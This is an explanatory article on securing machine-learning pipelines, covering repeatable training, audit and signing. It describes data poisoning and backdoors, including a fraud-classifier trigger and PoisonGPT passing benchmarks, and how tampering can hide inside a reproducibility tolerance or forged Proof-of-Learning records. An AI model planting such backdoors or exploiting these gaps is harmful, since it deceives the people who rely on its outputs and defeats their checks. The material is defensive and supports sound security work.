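# Security of machine-learning operations: repeatable training, vulnerability management, penetration testing and incident response for deployed models

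## How a machine-learning pipeline works and why ordinary software security does not fully cover it

Machine-learning operations (MLOps) covers training, storing, releasing, serving, monitoring and retraining machine-learning models, along with the tools that automate this work. It grew out of DevOps, in which developers and operations staff share automated tools and release small changes often. DevOps teams added security checks only after attackers had begun to exploit badly configured cloud services and unvetted open-source packages. *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, a practical guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), describes MLOps as now being at a similar turning point.

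Programmers write the code that sets a machine-learning model's general form, but they don't write out all of its behaviour. Training then runs the model on many examples and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the output fits the examples well. A model may have anywhere from thousands of weights, if it is small, to billions, if it is a large language model. An artefact is any file that a machine-learning pipeline uses or produces, such as a set of weights, a dataset, a configuration file or a container image (a package that holds a program with everything it needs to run). The platform is the underlying software, from the training cluster to the servers that answer requests.

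### The pipeline of a payments company

A hypothetical payments company runs two models. Its fraud classifier scores how likely a payment is to be fraudulent, based on the payment's details. The company retrains it every week, so about 52 versions a year go into production. Its support assistant answers customers' questions. The company built it from an open-weight language model, whose developer publishes the weights for download, and fine-tuned it by training it further on the company's own support conversations. The assistant answers one million requests a day, or about 12 a second, so a fault that affects one request in 100,000 occurs ten times a day.

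Work on the classifier starts with data collection. Engineers pull payment records from the company's databases, clean them, and label each one fraudulent or legitimate. The labels come from customers' disputes and from investigators. A training job then reads the data, code and settings, runs for some hours on a cluster, and writes out a file of weights. Evaluation runs the new model on payments held back from training and compares its scores with those of the current version. If the scores clear a pass mark, an automatic check called a release gate lets the model into the registry, the store of released versions. Model servers fetch the version labelled "production" and use it to score live payments. Monitoring records requests and answers and raises an alert when it detects drift, a change over time in the inputs or in the model's performance. A week later, the new payments and their labels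 go into the next training run.

The assistant goes through the same steps, with two additions. Its pipeline starts with weights that another organisation trained, and once deployed, it uses standing instructions and reference documents that staff can edit at any time.

| Stage | Artefacts | Who can change them |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Payment records, fraud labels, support conversations, cleaning code | Data engineers and fraud investigators; indirectly, anyone who makes a payment, files a dispute or writes to support |
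| Training | Training code, settings, container image, weights, run log | Data scientists and cluster administrators; the maintainers of imported libraries and of the base language model |
| Evaluation | Test sets, score reports, pass marks | Data scientists and test engineers |
| Registry | Numbered model versions, the "production" label | Machine-learning engineers and the automated release account |
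| Serving | Server images, endpoint settings, the assistant's instructions and documents | Machine-learning and infrastructure engineers, support staff |
| Monitoring | Request logs, drift reports, alert rules | Infrastructure engineers and anyone with write access to the logs |
| Retraining | The next dataset and the next weights | The scheduler's account, plus everyone who can change the data |

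A real organisation should draw up this table for itself before it buys any tool, because the right-hand column shows where an attacker could act. OpenSSF offers a template with nine stages and a named role for each, and assigns a product security engineer to all nine. People tend to leave out automated accounts, which often hold the widest permissions, or outsiders whose data or code enters the pipeline. A reviewer should compare the table with the permissions that the platform actually grants, and check especially carefully who can move the "production" label, because anyone who can move it can replace the model used for every payment without changing any code.

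### What differs from ordinary software

Conventional software security relies heavily on source code. Reviewers read a change before it ships, builders recompile a program to check that a released file is genuine, and administrators install a patch when someone finds a flaw, but none of these practices fully works for a model.

The most important difference is that a model's behaviour comes from data as well as code. At the payments company, the classifier learns from examples how to separate suspicious payments from normal ones, so someone who can alter the examples can change its behaviour without changing the code. Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the model learns behaviour an attacker wants. A crude attack makes the model worse. A careful attacker will aim for a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Suppose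 a fraud ring gets a few hundred payments into the training set, all with the same odd purchase reference and labelled "legitimate". The classifier may learn to pass any payment with that reference. Its evaluation scores would hardly move, because none of the test payments contain the reference.

*Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks on machine-learning pipelines, cites experiments in which poisoning 0.01 percent of a dataset was enough to cause the misclassifications an attacker wanted while overall accuracy stayed stable. A good accuracy score is therefore weak evidence that the data is clean. In a training set of ten million payments, 0.01 percent would be 1,000 records. The share an attacker needs depends on the model, the data and the goal, so this figure should not be used directly in a risk assessment for a fraud classifier.

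An attacker with write access to the weights can plant a backdoor directly, without tampering with the data. The backdoor is hard to spot because reviewers cannot read weights as they would source code. A change to the weights may alter billions of numbers, and no single number has a meaning that a reviewer could look up. The survey describes PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which a modified language model gave false answers on specific topics but still passed standard benchmarks. Testing can reveal a backdoor only if a tester happens to try the trigger or something close to it.

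Rebuilding a model is also a less useful check than rebuilding ordinary software. With some care, developers can compile the same source code twice and get identical files, so a mismatch points to tampering. Two training runs on the same data usually give different weights because random choices and the order of parallel calculations vary, so a mismatch alone does not show tampering.

Repair is also slower. Databricks, which sells a data and machine-learning platform, notes in its AI Security Framework that you often can't "untrain" a model. What the model learned from a record stays in its weights after someone deletes the record. Removing the influence of bad data generally means retraining on a corrected dataset. For the fraud classifier, that may require only one extra run of its weekly training. The assistant is harder to repair because the company can't fix a fault in the base weights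 itself. It can wait for the developer to publish a new version, switch to another model, or put a filter in front of the current one.

Finally, companies deliberately use production data to train the next model. Databricks, for example, lists building retraining datasets among the uses for its logs of requests and responses. Reusing this data gives outsiders a way to influence the model. Fraudsters can see which of their payments succeed, and a fraudulent payment that nobody disputes enters the training data a week later as an example of normal behaviour. The survey's early example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from public social media conversations until coordinated users degraded its behaviour. The survey also describes a campaign closer to fraud detection, against VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious files. According to the survey, attackers kept submitting borderline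 malware samples, which shifted what several commercial detectors counted as malicious until new variants could evade them.

### Four gaps in the Databricks framework

Version 2.0 of the Databricks framework, released in February 2025, lists 62 technical risks across 12 components of an AI system. Four of these risks concern how an organisation runs its machine learning. Each has one or more controls, numbered with the prefix DASF.

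| Risk | Databricks's name for it | Controls that Databricks assigns |
|---|---|---|
| 11.1 | Lack of MLOps — repeatable enforced standards | DASF 42, data-centric MLOps practices; also 44 (automated triggers) and 45 (model evaluation) |
| 12.1 | Lack of vulnerability management | DASF 38, penetration testing, red teaming, bug bounty and vulnerability management; DASF 63, software updates |
| 12.2 | Lack of penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounty | DASF 39, incident response team |
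| 12.3 | Lack of incident response | DASF 39, incident response team |

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a system to find weaknesses that an intruder could exploit, carried out within an agreed scope and rules. Red teaming is a looser exercise in which people play the attacker. A bug bounty pays outsiders who report flaws.

In risk 11.1, "repeatable" refers mainly to the process. Databricks worries that practitioners may skip security controls because moving data and models between stages is laborious, and it wants development, staging and production kept separate. Repeating an individual training run falls under risk 5.1, which covers the tracking and reproducibility of experiments.

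DASF 38 has penetration testing in its title, but the framework lists it only under risk 12.1 and refers readers to the incident response team for the penetration-testing gap. Both the list of risks and the list of controls show this assignment. It is probably a mistake, and DASF 38 is the sensible place to look for both risk 12.1 and the penetration-testing gap.

The numbering matters less than the fact that Databricks is a vendor. It describes its controls as applicable on any platform, but it marks DASF 38, 39 and 63 as "out-of-the-box", meaning that customers get them with the product. Of the four controls that matter most here, only DASF 42 is tagged "implementation", meaning that the customer has to do the work. The text under the three out-of-the-box headings largely describes Databricks' own vulnerability programme, round-the-clock response team and automatic updates to customers'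 clusters. If the payments company bought the platform, it would get all of these, but it would still need someone to attack its support assistant and to decide which version of the fraud classifier to restore after an incident. Under risk 11.1, Databricks also suggests that many organisations will find it simplest to run machine learning on the platform that already manages their production data. That may well be right, since fewer copies of data mean fewer places to guard, but Databricks sells such a platform and so has an interest in giving this advice.

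A later extension, which Databricks lists as version 3.0, covers AI agents, which are systems that plan and take actions with software tools. It adds 35 risks, bringing the totals to 97 risks and 73 controls. For the older risks it refers readers to version 2.0, so the wording of the four gaps is unchanged. It makes DASF 38 more specific by adding Databricks's own deadlines for dealing with vulnerabilities, which are 14 days for critical ones, 30 for high severity and 60 for medium.

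### How much of this is special to machine learning

An organisation without patching, penetration tests or an incident plan arguably has a security problem whether or not it runs any models. Databricks partly agrees, writing under risk 12.1 that attackers need not target the algorithms, because "compromising the layers underlying AI/ML systems is often easier." It also refers to abundant real-world evidence that attackers use simple tactics, but gives no cases at that point. *Towards Secure MLOps* supplies some, including the ShadowRay campaign, in which intruders reached more than five thousand servers through an interface that required no login.

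Calefato, Lanubile and Quaranta (2024) tried to separate risks specific to machine learning from those common to all software in *Security Risks and Best Practices of MLOps*. They reviewed 13 sources, selected from 60 candidates, including academic papers, blog posts and company documents, and identified 15 risks and 27 recommended practices. They judged most of these familiar from ordinary cybersecurity. The familiar risks include malicious insiders and unauthorised access, and the familiar remedies include encryption, isolated networks and minimal permissions. The risks they considered specific to machine learning were data poisoning, adversarial attacks (inputs crafted to make a model err) and model inversion (working back from a model's outputs to its training data). They added that many old risks now have new targets, so protections for databases and servers must also cover training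 sets and weights.

This review acknowledges that its evidence is thin. Only one of the 13 sources is academic, and most of the rest are blog posts or vendors' articles from 2021 to 2023. The review therefore records what practitioners were writing about, which may differ a good deal from what attackers were doing. Nine of the 13 sources recommend monitoring models and pipelines with metrics and logs. Two recommend security testing, two recommend preparing for incidents, and one recommends scanning software dependencies for known vulnerabilities. Repeatable training is not among the 27 practices. This evidence suggests that the advice had the same gaps that Databricks names.

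*Towards Secure MLOps* builds on that review by tying each attack to a stage of the pipeline. It draws most of its attacks from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques against AI systems, and sorts 29 of them into three groups: design and setup, model development and evaluation, and operations. It classes only about a quarter as traditional IT attacks. That share is weaker evidence than it may seem that machine learning is a special case, because the list does not show how often each technique is used, and the supporting examples mix real incidents with laboratory demonstrations. The classification is also debatable, since the survey's parallel list of defences puts code signing and input validation outside traditional IT, although both are long-standing practice in ordinary software.

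OpenSSF maps ten machine-learning threats from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of security risks, onto its nine stages. Supply-chain attacks, which arrive through someone else's code, data or model, appear at eight stages, and data poisoning appears at five. OpenSSF also notes that data scientists and machine-learning engineers know much less about security on average than conventional software developers, so familiar security mistakes are likely to recur in machine learning.

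Attackers can combine conventional techniques with ones specific to machine learning, which a count of each kind does not capture. In one exercise that the survey describes, a red team entered Microsoft's Azure machine-learning service with compromised credentials, gained administrator rights, and then corrupted model outputs and copied training data. The team got in by entirely conventional means, but a standard clean-up, with new passwords and rebuilt servers, would leave much of the damage in place.

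The four operational gaps differ in how far ordinary security remedies still work. Vulnerability management, as Databricks words it, carries over from ordinary software security. Risk 12.1 covers software vulnerabilities, and the payments company can patch its model server in much the same way as its web server. A flaw in the model's weights is a new kind of problem, and there is usually no patch for it. Databricks lists backdoors and data poisoning separately, as risks 7.1 and 3.1, so the company could close all four operational gaps as Databricks words them and still release a classifier with a backdoor.

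Penetration testing combines work inherited from ordinary software security, such as attacking the registry's login page, with work that is specific to machine learning. Testing the assistant's behaviour is partly new because the same request can fail many times and then succeed, so the finding is a success rate rather than a yes or no. An attack that works once in 10,000 attempts may look negligible in a short test, but 10,000 attempts would be only one percent of the assistant's daily traffic.

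The lack of repeatable standards is an old problem that machine learning worsens. Well-run software teams already use separate environments and approval steps, but here these must also cover datasets and weights, and rebuilding a file is no longer enough to tell whether it is genuine. Machine learning also makes incident response harder. Teams still have to contain the attack, remove the cause and restore the service, but restoring an earlier version of the fraud classifier helps only if that version is clean. If poisoned payments entered the data six weeks ago, about six weekly versions may carry the effect, and the next scheduled training run will reproduce it unless someone finds and removes the records.

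## Making a training run repeatable

In ordinary software, a reproducible build lets anyone check a released program without trusting the people who released it. The developers publish the source code and exact instructions for compiling it. A stranger follows them on another computer and computes a hash of the result, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes. If the stranger's hash matches the published one, the released program came from the published source. If an attacker had tampered with the program on the developers' build server, the hashes wouldn't match.

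*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) applies this idea to AI models and treats exact repetition as a solvable engineering problem. But by default, two untampered training runs rarely produce identical models, so comparing hashes is useless for detecting tampering until the payments company has removed the harmless causes of difference.

### What a repeated run can prove

A training run is repeatable bit for bit if a second run produces exactly the same weights. If an independent person repeats the run and gets the same hash, a defender can conclude that the released weights came from the recorded data, code and settings, and that nobody swapped the file or added training data. The match does not show that the recorded data is clean. If fraudsters poisoned the payment data before the company saved it, every repeat will produce a model with the same backdoor. The second run also needs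 its own machines and accounts, because a tampered training server could produce the same bad weights twice.

People use "deterministic" and "reproducible" inconsistently. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) present a language model whose training outsiders can check step by step. They call a computation deterministic if it gives the same result on the same machine, and reproducible only if it also gives that result on different hardware. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide to the chipmaker's training software, uses "reproducible" less strictly, for a run with fixed seeds that follows the same path on the same hardware and software. A reviewer told that a pipeline is reproducible should ask on which machines, and whether anyone has compared hashes.

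A weaker standard is repetition within a tolerance, where the second model only has to perform about as well as the first, by a measure and margin chosen in advance. Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, did this with an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute had trained the original on GPUs, the parallel processors that most machine learning runs on. The Google team retrained it on Google's TPU chips with different software and matched the original's results on data kept out of training. This is good evidence that the published recipe yields a model of this quality, but weak evidence about the institute's particular file, since a slightly altered file could match just as well.

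Many organisations keep complete records of their training runs but never repeat one. The payments company might know which dataset, code and settings went into each weekly version. If investigators find poisoned payments, they can list the versions trained on them. But they can't show that the weights in the registry came from the recorded inputs, and an attacker who can edit the records can mislead them unless the entries are signed.

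### Why identical runs diverge

In each training step, the software takes a batch of examples, works out how each weight should change to reduce the error, adds up those changes over the batch, and updates the weights. The next step starts from the updated weights, so a tiny early difference carries forward and usually grows.

Some of the randomness is deliberate. The weights start at random values, and the software shuffles the examples and often switches off random parts of the network during training so that it doesn't memorise the data. These choices come from pseudo-random number generators, which produce the same sequence whenever they start from the same number, the seed. Fixing the seed therefore repeats the choices, at least on one type of machine. Donaghy and colleagues point out that one seed gives different random numbers on a CPU, on NVIDIA's GPUs and on Apple's. They propose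 a generator that computes each random value from the seed and the value's position, so that the values are the same on all three.

A fixed shuffle doesn't guarantee a fixed data order. Several processes usually load the data in parallel, and whichever finishes first may deliver its examples first. Changing the number of GPUs can also regroup the examples. Donaghy and colleagues avoid this by defining one numbered stream of training text before dividing it among the machines, so adding a machine changes which machine processes a piece but not the order of the stream. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) describes a data loader that similarly keeps each step's batch identical across different numbers of GPUs, as long as the data recipe stays fixed.

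The data may also have changed. At the payments company, customers dispute payments weeks after making them, and each dispute can change a payment's label from "legitimate" to "fraudulent". An engineer who reruns last month's query will get last month's payments with their current labels.

Libraries and drivers also introduce differences. A new version may use a different algorithm for the same operation. Even a single version can vary between runs, because some GPU libraries time several algorithms when training starts and keep whichever is fastest that time.

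The hardest cause to remove is the way computers add. Single precision, a common number format in machine learning, keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Near 100,000,000 the numbers it can represent lie 8 apart, so 100,000,001 rounds back to 100,000,000. The order of a sum then changes its result:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from Thinking Machines Lab, shows that the order of addition can change a computed total. It adds four numbers and their negatives in 10,000 shuffled orders and gets 102 different totals, although the true sum is zero. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of threads, and some of its programs add the partial results in whatever order the threads finish. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large language model from China, identifies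 this varying order as the typical source of nondeterminism in training.

Results can also differ between hardware even when the order is fixed. One chip may compute a × b + c as a single operation and round once, while another multiplies, rounds, adds and rounds again. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, whereas NVIDIA's keep them by default. The deterministic mode of a typical machine-learning framework doesn't remove these differences, so the payments company can expect a bit-for-bit match only on the GPU model it originally used.

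### How large the differences are

In a classic 2020 study, *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, Pham, Qian and colleagues trained an image classifier 16 times with the same data, seeds, libraries and GPU model. Accuracy ranged from 77.3 to 80.2 percent, and only the software's implementation and the GPU's arithmetic could have caused the spread. Accuracy on pictures of camels ranged from 38.1 to 90.5 percent, but those rates equal 8 and 19 out of 21, so they may rest on very few test images. The team also surveyed 901 researchers and practitioners, of whom 83.8 percent didn't know or weren't sure that such variation existed.

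Repeated training runs can also produce models with nearly the same accuracy but different predictions. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, five times with fixed seeds. Its accuracy stayed near 76.6 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points. Yet on average, two of the models disagreed on about 14.68 percent of the test images. They made about the same number of mistakes, but on different images. For the payments company, this would mean that two versions of its model with equal accuracy block different customers.

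*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that, with every source of randomness except the processor removed, repeated training runs on a CPU agreed on every prediction, while on a GPU the weights diverged within 100 steps. In *Examining the Effect of Implementation Factors on Deep Learning Reproducibility*, Coakley, Kirkpatrick and Gundersen (2023) ran three experiments five times each in 52 combinations of hardware and software, and found that changing the combination alone could move accuracy by more than six percent.

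These figures come from small image models and old library versions, so the company shouldn't use them as its own tolerance. Its classifier may not be a neural network, since many teams score payments with decision trees. *mlf-core* (2021), a framework for deterministic training, found that XGBoost, a popular decision-tree library, gave fully deterministic results on a single GPU. The quickest way to find out how much the company's own runs vary is to train the model twice and compare the results.

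### Repeating an answer

A deployed model can also give different answers to the same question without being retrained. This can make it harder to replay a harmful answer from the support assistant's logs or test whether a fix worked. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, usually choosing at random among likely tokens. At temperature 0 it always chooses the most likely token, so the same question should give the same answer.

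Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and more differences followed.

The article shows that a model's answer to a request can depend on how busy the server is. The server processes several requests together as a batch, the size of the batch depends on traffic, and the GPU programs split their sums differently for different batch sizes. Engineers had commonly blamed GPU threads finishing in an unpredictable order, but that is mostly wrong for answering requests, since the relevant programs give the same output for exactly the same batch. With replacement programs that add in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers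 were identical.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the GPUs, like changing the batch size, alters a model's answers. This especially affects models that reason at length, because an early rounding difference can change the reasoning that follows. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) got identical outputs in its tests when it fixed the GPU model, the software versions, the number format of the weights and the number of GPUs sharing each calculation. The exceptions were some models whose weights had been compressed to integers.

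If batch size affected the production server's sums, an investigator who replays a request on a deterministic test server may never reproduce the answer the customer saw. The company therefore has to log the answers or run production in deterministic mode too.

### A procedure for the fraud classifier

The steps below start with the inputs and end with the comparison, because there is little point in looking for rounding differences while the dataset is still changing.

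1. Version the data. Save an unchangeable copy of the payments and labels for each run, with a manifest that lists every file and its hash. Saving the query is not enough, since labels change. At one kilobyte a payment, ten million payments take ten gigabytes, so 52 weekly copies would fill about half a terabyte a year.

2. Pin the environment by digest. A digest is a hash that identifies one exact container image, whereas a tag such as "latest" may point to a different image tomorrow. Record the GPU model and driver version as well, because they lie outside the image. A pinned image doesn't receive security fixes by itself, so someone has to move the pin deliberately.

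3. Fix the seeds and the data order. Set the seed of every generator that the code uses, and fix the number of loading processes. Derive the seed from a rule, such as the version number, so that nobody can try hundreds of seeds and keep the model that suits them.

4. Switch on deterministic operations. The details vary by framework. vLLM's *Reproducibility* gives a recipe for language models that turns on a deterministic mode in the training software, fixes the pattern in which GPUs combine their results (NCCL_ALGO=Ring) and sets the working memory of NVIDIA's matrix library (CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG=:4096:8). It also removes one fast attention package altogether.

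5. Run twice. A colleague should do the second run from the records alone, on another machine with the same GPU model. It makes sense to begin with 100 steps, which is often enough for a GPU difference to appear.

6. Compare hashes of the weights. Use SHA-256 or another hash that resists forgery. Some researchers use MD5, which is adequate for spotting accidents, but attackers can construct two files with the same MD5 hash. If the hashes differ, compare those from intermediate steps to find where the runs parted.

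7. Set a tolerance if exact repetition proves impractical. Run the clean pipeline perhaps ten times, measure how far the results spread, and write down the limit before anyone examines a suspect model. Count changed decisions and missed fraud, as well as overall accuracy.

Comparing the bits of two runs is a stricter test than comparing their training curves in step 6, and it points to the operation where the trouble began. Two runs can differ and still have similar error curves. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues warn in *OpGuard*, a debugging system for large training runs, that such aggregate signals are noisy and that a fault can get lost among millions of operations.

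A reviewer should ask for the manifest, the image digest and the two hashes, and check who carried out the second run. If the hashes differ, the reviewer should see the clean runs used to set the tolerance and the date it was set. The best test is to pick an old version at random and ask the team to rebuild it, which tends to reveal missing files and forgotten manual steps quickly.

### What exact repetition costs

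Deterministic software is often slower because it can't always use the fastest way to split a sum. The slowdown varies enormously with the model, the hardware and the kind of repeatability required. In tests by Zhuang and colleagues on an old GPU, ten well-known networks took between 1.01 and 2.11 times as long to train deterministically. The overhead of "up to 746%" often quoted from their work comes from a small network with unusually large filters on the same GPU. Their chart sets ordinary training at 100 percent, so that network took about seven and a half times the usual GPU time.

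Newer work has reduced the slowdown in some settings. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) reports a one percent slowdown from replacing the one operation that made a small medical model vary between runs. For serving language models, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) builds on the batch-independent programs from Thinking Machines Lab. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* puts the resulting overhead at about 34 percent. *Detent* (2026) describes a way to serve repeatable answers at close to normal speed, and *DeepSeek-V4* reports minimal overhead for deterministic programs in both training and serving.

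*Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (Zhu, Xin and colleagues, 2026) changes how sums are calculated in reinforcement learning, in which a language model learns from scores on its own answers. One program generates the answers and another trains on them, and both should calculate the same probability for each token. Forcing both programs to add in one agreed order can reduce training throughput by up to 91 percent. The team instead converts partial sums to integers, whose total is the same in any order, or divides the work so that each GPU computes complete results and no partial sums need adding. This makes the two programs agree within one run, which is a narrower result than making the whole run repeatable.

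| Work | What became exact | Time relative to ordinary software |
|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and colleagues | Training ten image networks on one older GPU model | 1.01 to 2.11 times |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Answers from an eight-billion-weight language model | 1.6 to 2.1 times |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Training a language model across different kinds of hardware | About 5 times |
| Zhu and colleagues | Agreement between generating and training programs | 0.98 to 1.04 times |

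Matching results across different hardware still makes training much slower. Donaghy and colleagues trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 48 GPUs for 27.8 days. Their figure of a fivefold slowdown excludes the hash they computed at every step. At the speeds they report, ordinary software would have processed the same text in about four days, so the actual run took nearly seven times as long. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) gets identical results on three generations of NVIDIA GPU, but only for one type of layer.

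For the weekly classifier, exact repetition on one GPU model is probably worth the money. If an ordinary run takes three hours and a deterministic one takes six, training twice deterministically takes nine more GPU-hours a week than a single ordinary run. Exact repetition is harder to justify for the assistant. The company can repeat its own fine-tuning, but it can't repeat the base model's original training without the developer's data and a great deal of computing power. Early experiments that will never reach production don't need exact repetition. It also doesn't make sense to keep obsolete GPUs just to rebuild old versions, since the company can store the old weights and their hashes.

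Repeating a training run exactly also does not keep poisoned payments out of the training data. If the budget covers only one measure, checking the incoming data may well be the better choice.

### Checking someone else's run by repeating it

Retraining can also settle whether a contractor trained a model as agreed, but the client hired the contractor because it couldn't do the training itself. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check training without trusting the trainer or repeating the whole run.

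*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed that trainers save intermediate versions of the model, together with the data that led from each version to the next. A verifier repeats the training between some of these versions and accepts the proof if each repeated stretch ends close enough to the next saved version. The scheme relies on training being hard to run backwards. A thief who has only the final weights should need at least as much computation as the original training to invent a convincing history.

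Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) disproved that assumption within months in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*. They adjusted data points until a training step on them appeared to lead to a model of their choice. They could then fabricate intermediate versions with matching data and produce a valid proof with far less work than honest training. Later papers, including *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), found further ways to forge proofs. Forgery is possible because the verifier has to allow for rounding differences and so accepts results that are only "close enough".

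*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) aims to make training verifiable despite variation between hardware. The scheme is "optimistic" because the client accepts the model unless it has grounds for suspicion. If it does, the client asks an auditor to repeat the training, possibly on a different type of GPU.

The trainer and the auditor both calculate in higher precision than the final weights need and round after each layer. Most hardware differences affect only the last digits, so rounding removes them. But values on opposite sides of a rounding boundary still round differently. For example, if the trainer's GPU gives 2.4999 and the auditor's gives 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers yields 2 and 3. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded values near a boundary, and the auditor rounds them the same way. Each party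 also hashes its intermediate weights and combines the hashes in pairs until one remains, forming a Merkle tree. If the final hashes differ, the parties work down the tree to the first disagreement, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,024 saved points. A judge then only has to repeat the short stretch of training in dispute.

The team got exactly matching results on three types of NVIDIA GPU when training ResNet-50 and fine-tuning GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. Training ResNet-50 produced over 90 megabytes of rounding records per step, or roughly seven terabytes for the full run of about 78,000 steps, and the auditor used only a minute fraction of them. The team left training across many GPUs to future work, and the client still needs an auditor whom it trusts and to whom the trainer will show the weights.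 Cryptographic proofs would remove the need for an auditor, but one that the team cites took 22 minutes for a single training step on 16 images.

Donaghy and colleagues eliminate the rounding records by making every type of hardware add in the same order. They publish a hash for each step and the weights for every hundredth, so a volunteer can replay one step of the 48-GPU run on a single consumer machine. If a trainer had swapped the weights at one of the run's roughly 85,000 steps, auditors who checked 1,000 steps at random would miss the swap about 99 times in 100. The guarantee therefore holds only once volunteers have checked every step, and it relies on a proprietary library from Gensyn, the company that trained the model.

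### How tampering hides inside a tolerance

Suppose the payments company settles for a tolerance and tests each rerun on one million held-back payments, of which 2,000 are fraudulent. An insider alters the released weights so that the classifier misses 500 frauds it would otherwise have caught, a quarter of the fraud in the test set. Overall accuracy falls by 0.05 percentage points. That equals one standard deviation of the harmless variation Zhuang and colleagues measured in ResNet-50, so a limit based on similar variation would accept the altered model.

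A separate limit on missed fraud would expose this change, but keeping that limit tight is hard. In a test with photographs of celebrities, Zhuang and colleagues found that harmless randomness had its largest effects on groups with few positive examples. For one of these groups, the rate of missed positives varied 4.6 times as much as it did for the whole dataset. Fraud is also rare, so the company may have to allow the most variation in missed fraud, where an attacker would want to hide a change. A backdoor whose trigger is missing from the test payments would stay within both limits.

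Measuring the distance between two sets of weights doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker can start from the honest weights and search for a small, harmful change within the permitted distance. Even the rounding records of Srivastava and colleagues leave a little freedom. If a dishonest trainer knows which GPU the auditor uses and finds 20 calculations near a rounding boundary, it could choose among about a million combinations of rounding decisions. Srivastava and colleagues consider this a limited threat because every resulting model comes from the agreed data and settings, and the trainer couldn't use the trick to plant a backdoor of its choice. They leave open what a trainer could achieve by choosing among these models.

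When a model is as cheap to train as the fraud classifier, it is simpler for the company to have a separate team retrain it on trusted machines and release the weights from that second run. The company then doesn't have to decide whether the original file was close enough to the retrained one, but it still has to trust the data and the second set of machines.

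## Recording and proving where a model came from

Suppose the payments company's registry holds fraud classifiers named "final", "final_fixed" and "v2". Investigators discover that fraudsters tampered with September's payment records, but nobody can tell them which of these models were trained on the altered records. The engineer who trained "final_fixed" has left, and the team can't repeat the training run because it doesn't know which data and code to use. Public hubs where developers share models have the same problem on a larger scale. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) noted in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that nothing on hubs such as Kaggle and Hugging Face showed whether an uploaded model matched the one its developers had trained.

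The company needs provenance, which is a record of the data, code, settings and machines that produced an artefact. It also needs a way to tell whether someone has since altered the record or the model.

### What a registry record needs

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists the facts that a pipeline should record about a model's training and release. The table applies that list to the payments company. The last two rows, for the parent model and approvals, are additions because the paper's list has no separate entry for either.

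| Field | What the record should hold |
|---|---|
| Identity | Version number and one hash for the complete set of files |
| Data | Hash of the dataset's manifest, and the rule for sampling payments |
| Code | Exact version of the training code and configuration |
| Environment | Digest of the container image, and library versions |
| Settings | Learning rate, batch size and random seeds |
| Hardware | GPU model and driver version |
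| Run | Start and end times, and hashes of the log and output files |
| File format | Format of the weights, and whether any file contains code |
| Checks | Scan results and evaluation scores, with the versions of the tools |
| Permissions | Network, disk and GPU access that the model needs when deployed |
| Parent model | For the assistant, the source and hash of the base weights |
| Approval | Who approved the release and who moved the "production" label |

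The pipeline should write this record automatically, because people forget to fill in forms. It should identify each input by its hash, since the data behind a name can change. Tan and colleagues propose recording some values, such as seeds and driver versions, only as hashes. A company can then commit to a value without publishing it, but it also has to keep the seed, because an engineer can't rerun training from the seed's hash.

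### How signing and verification work

An attacker who can edit the registry can replace both a model and the hash stored beside it. A digital signature protects against this. The signer uses a private key to compute a short value from the data. Anyone with the matching public key can check that value, but nobody can feasibly produce a valid one for altered data without the private key.

A model usually consists of several files, including weights, configuration and, for a language model, the tokenizer that splits text into tokens. If a company signed each file separately, an attacker could combine validly signed files from different versions. To prevent this, the specification introduced in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) uses one signature for the whole set.

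1. Hash every file. The software can hash several files, or pieces of one large file, at the same time. At one gigabyte a second, 16 gigabytes of weights would take 16 seconds even without this.

2. Write a manifest of the files' paths and hashes in a standard form. The software can also hash the list itself, giving one root hash that identifies the whole model in other documents.

3. Sign the manifest. The signature goes into a separate file, so signing works with any model format.

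4. Log the signature in a place where nobody can quietly delete or change an entry.

5. Verify at upload, at release and at load. The verifier checks the signature, confirms that it came from the expected signer, hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.

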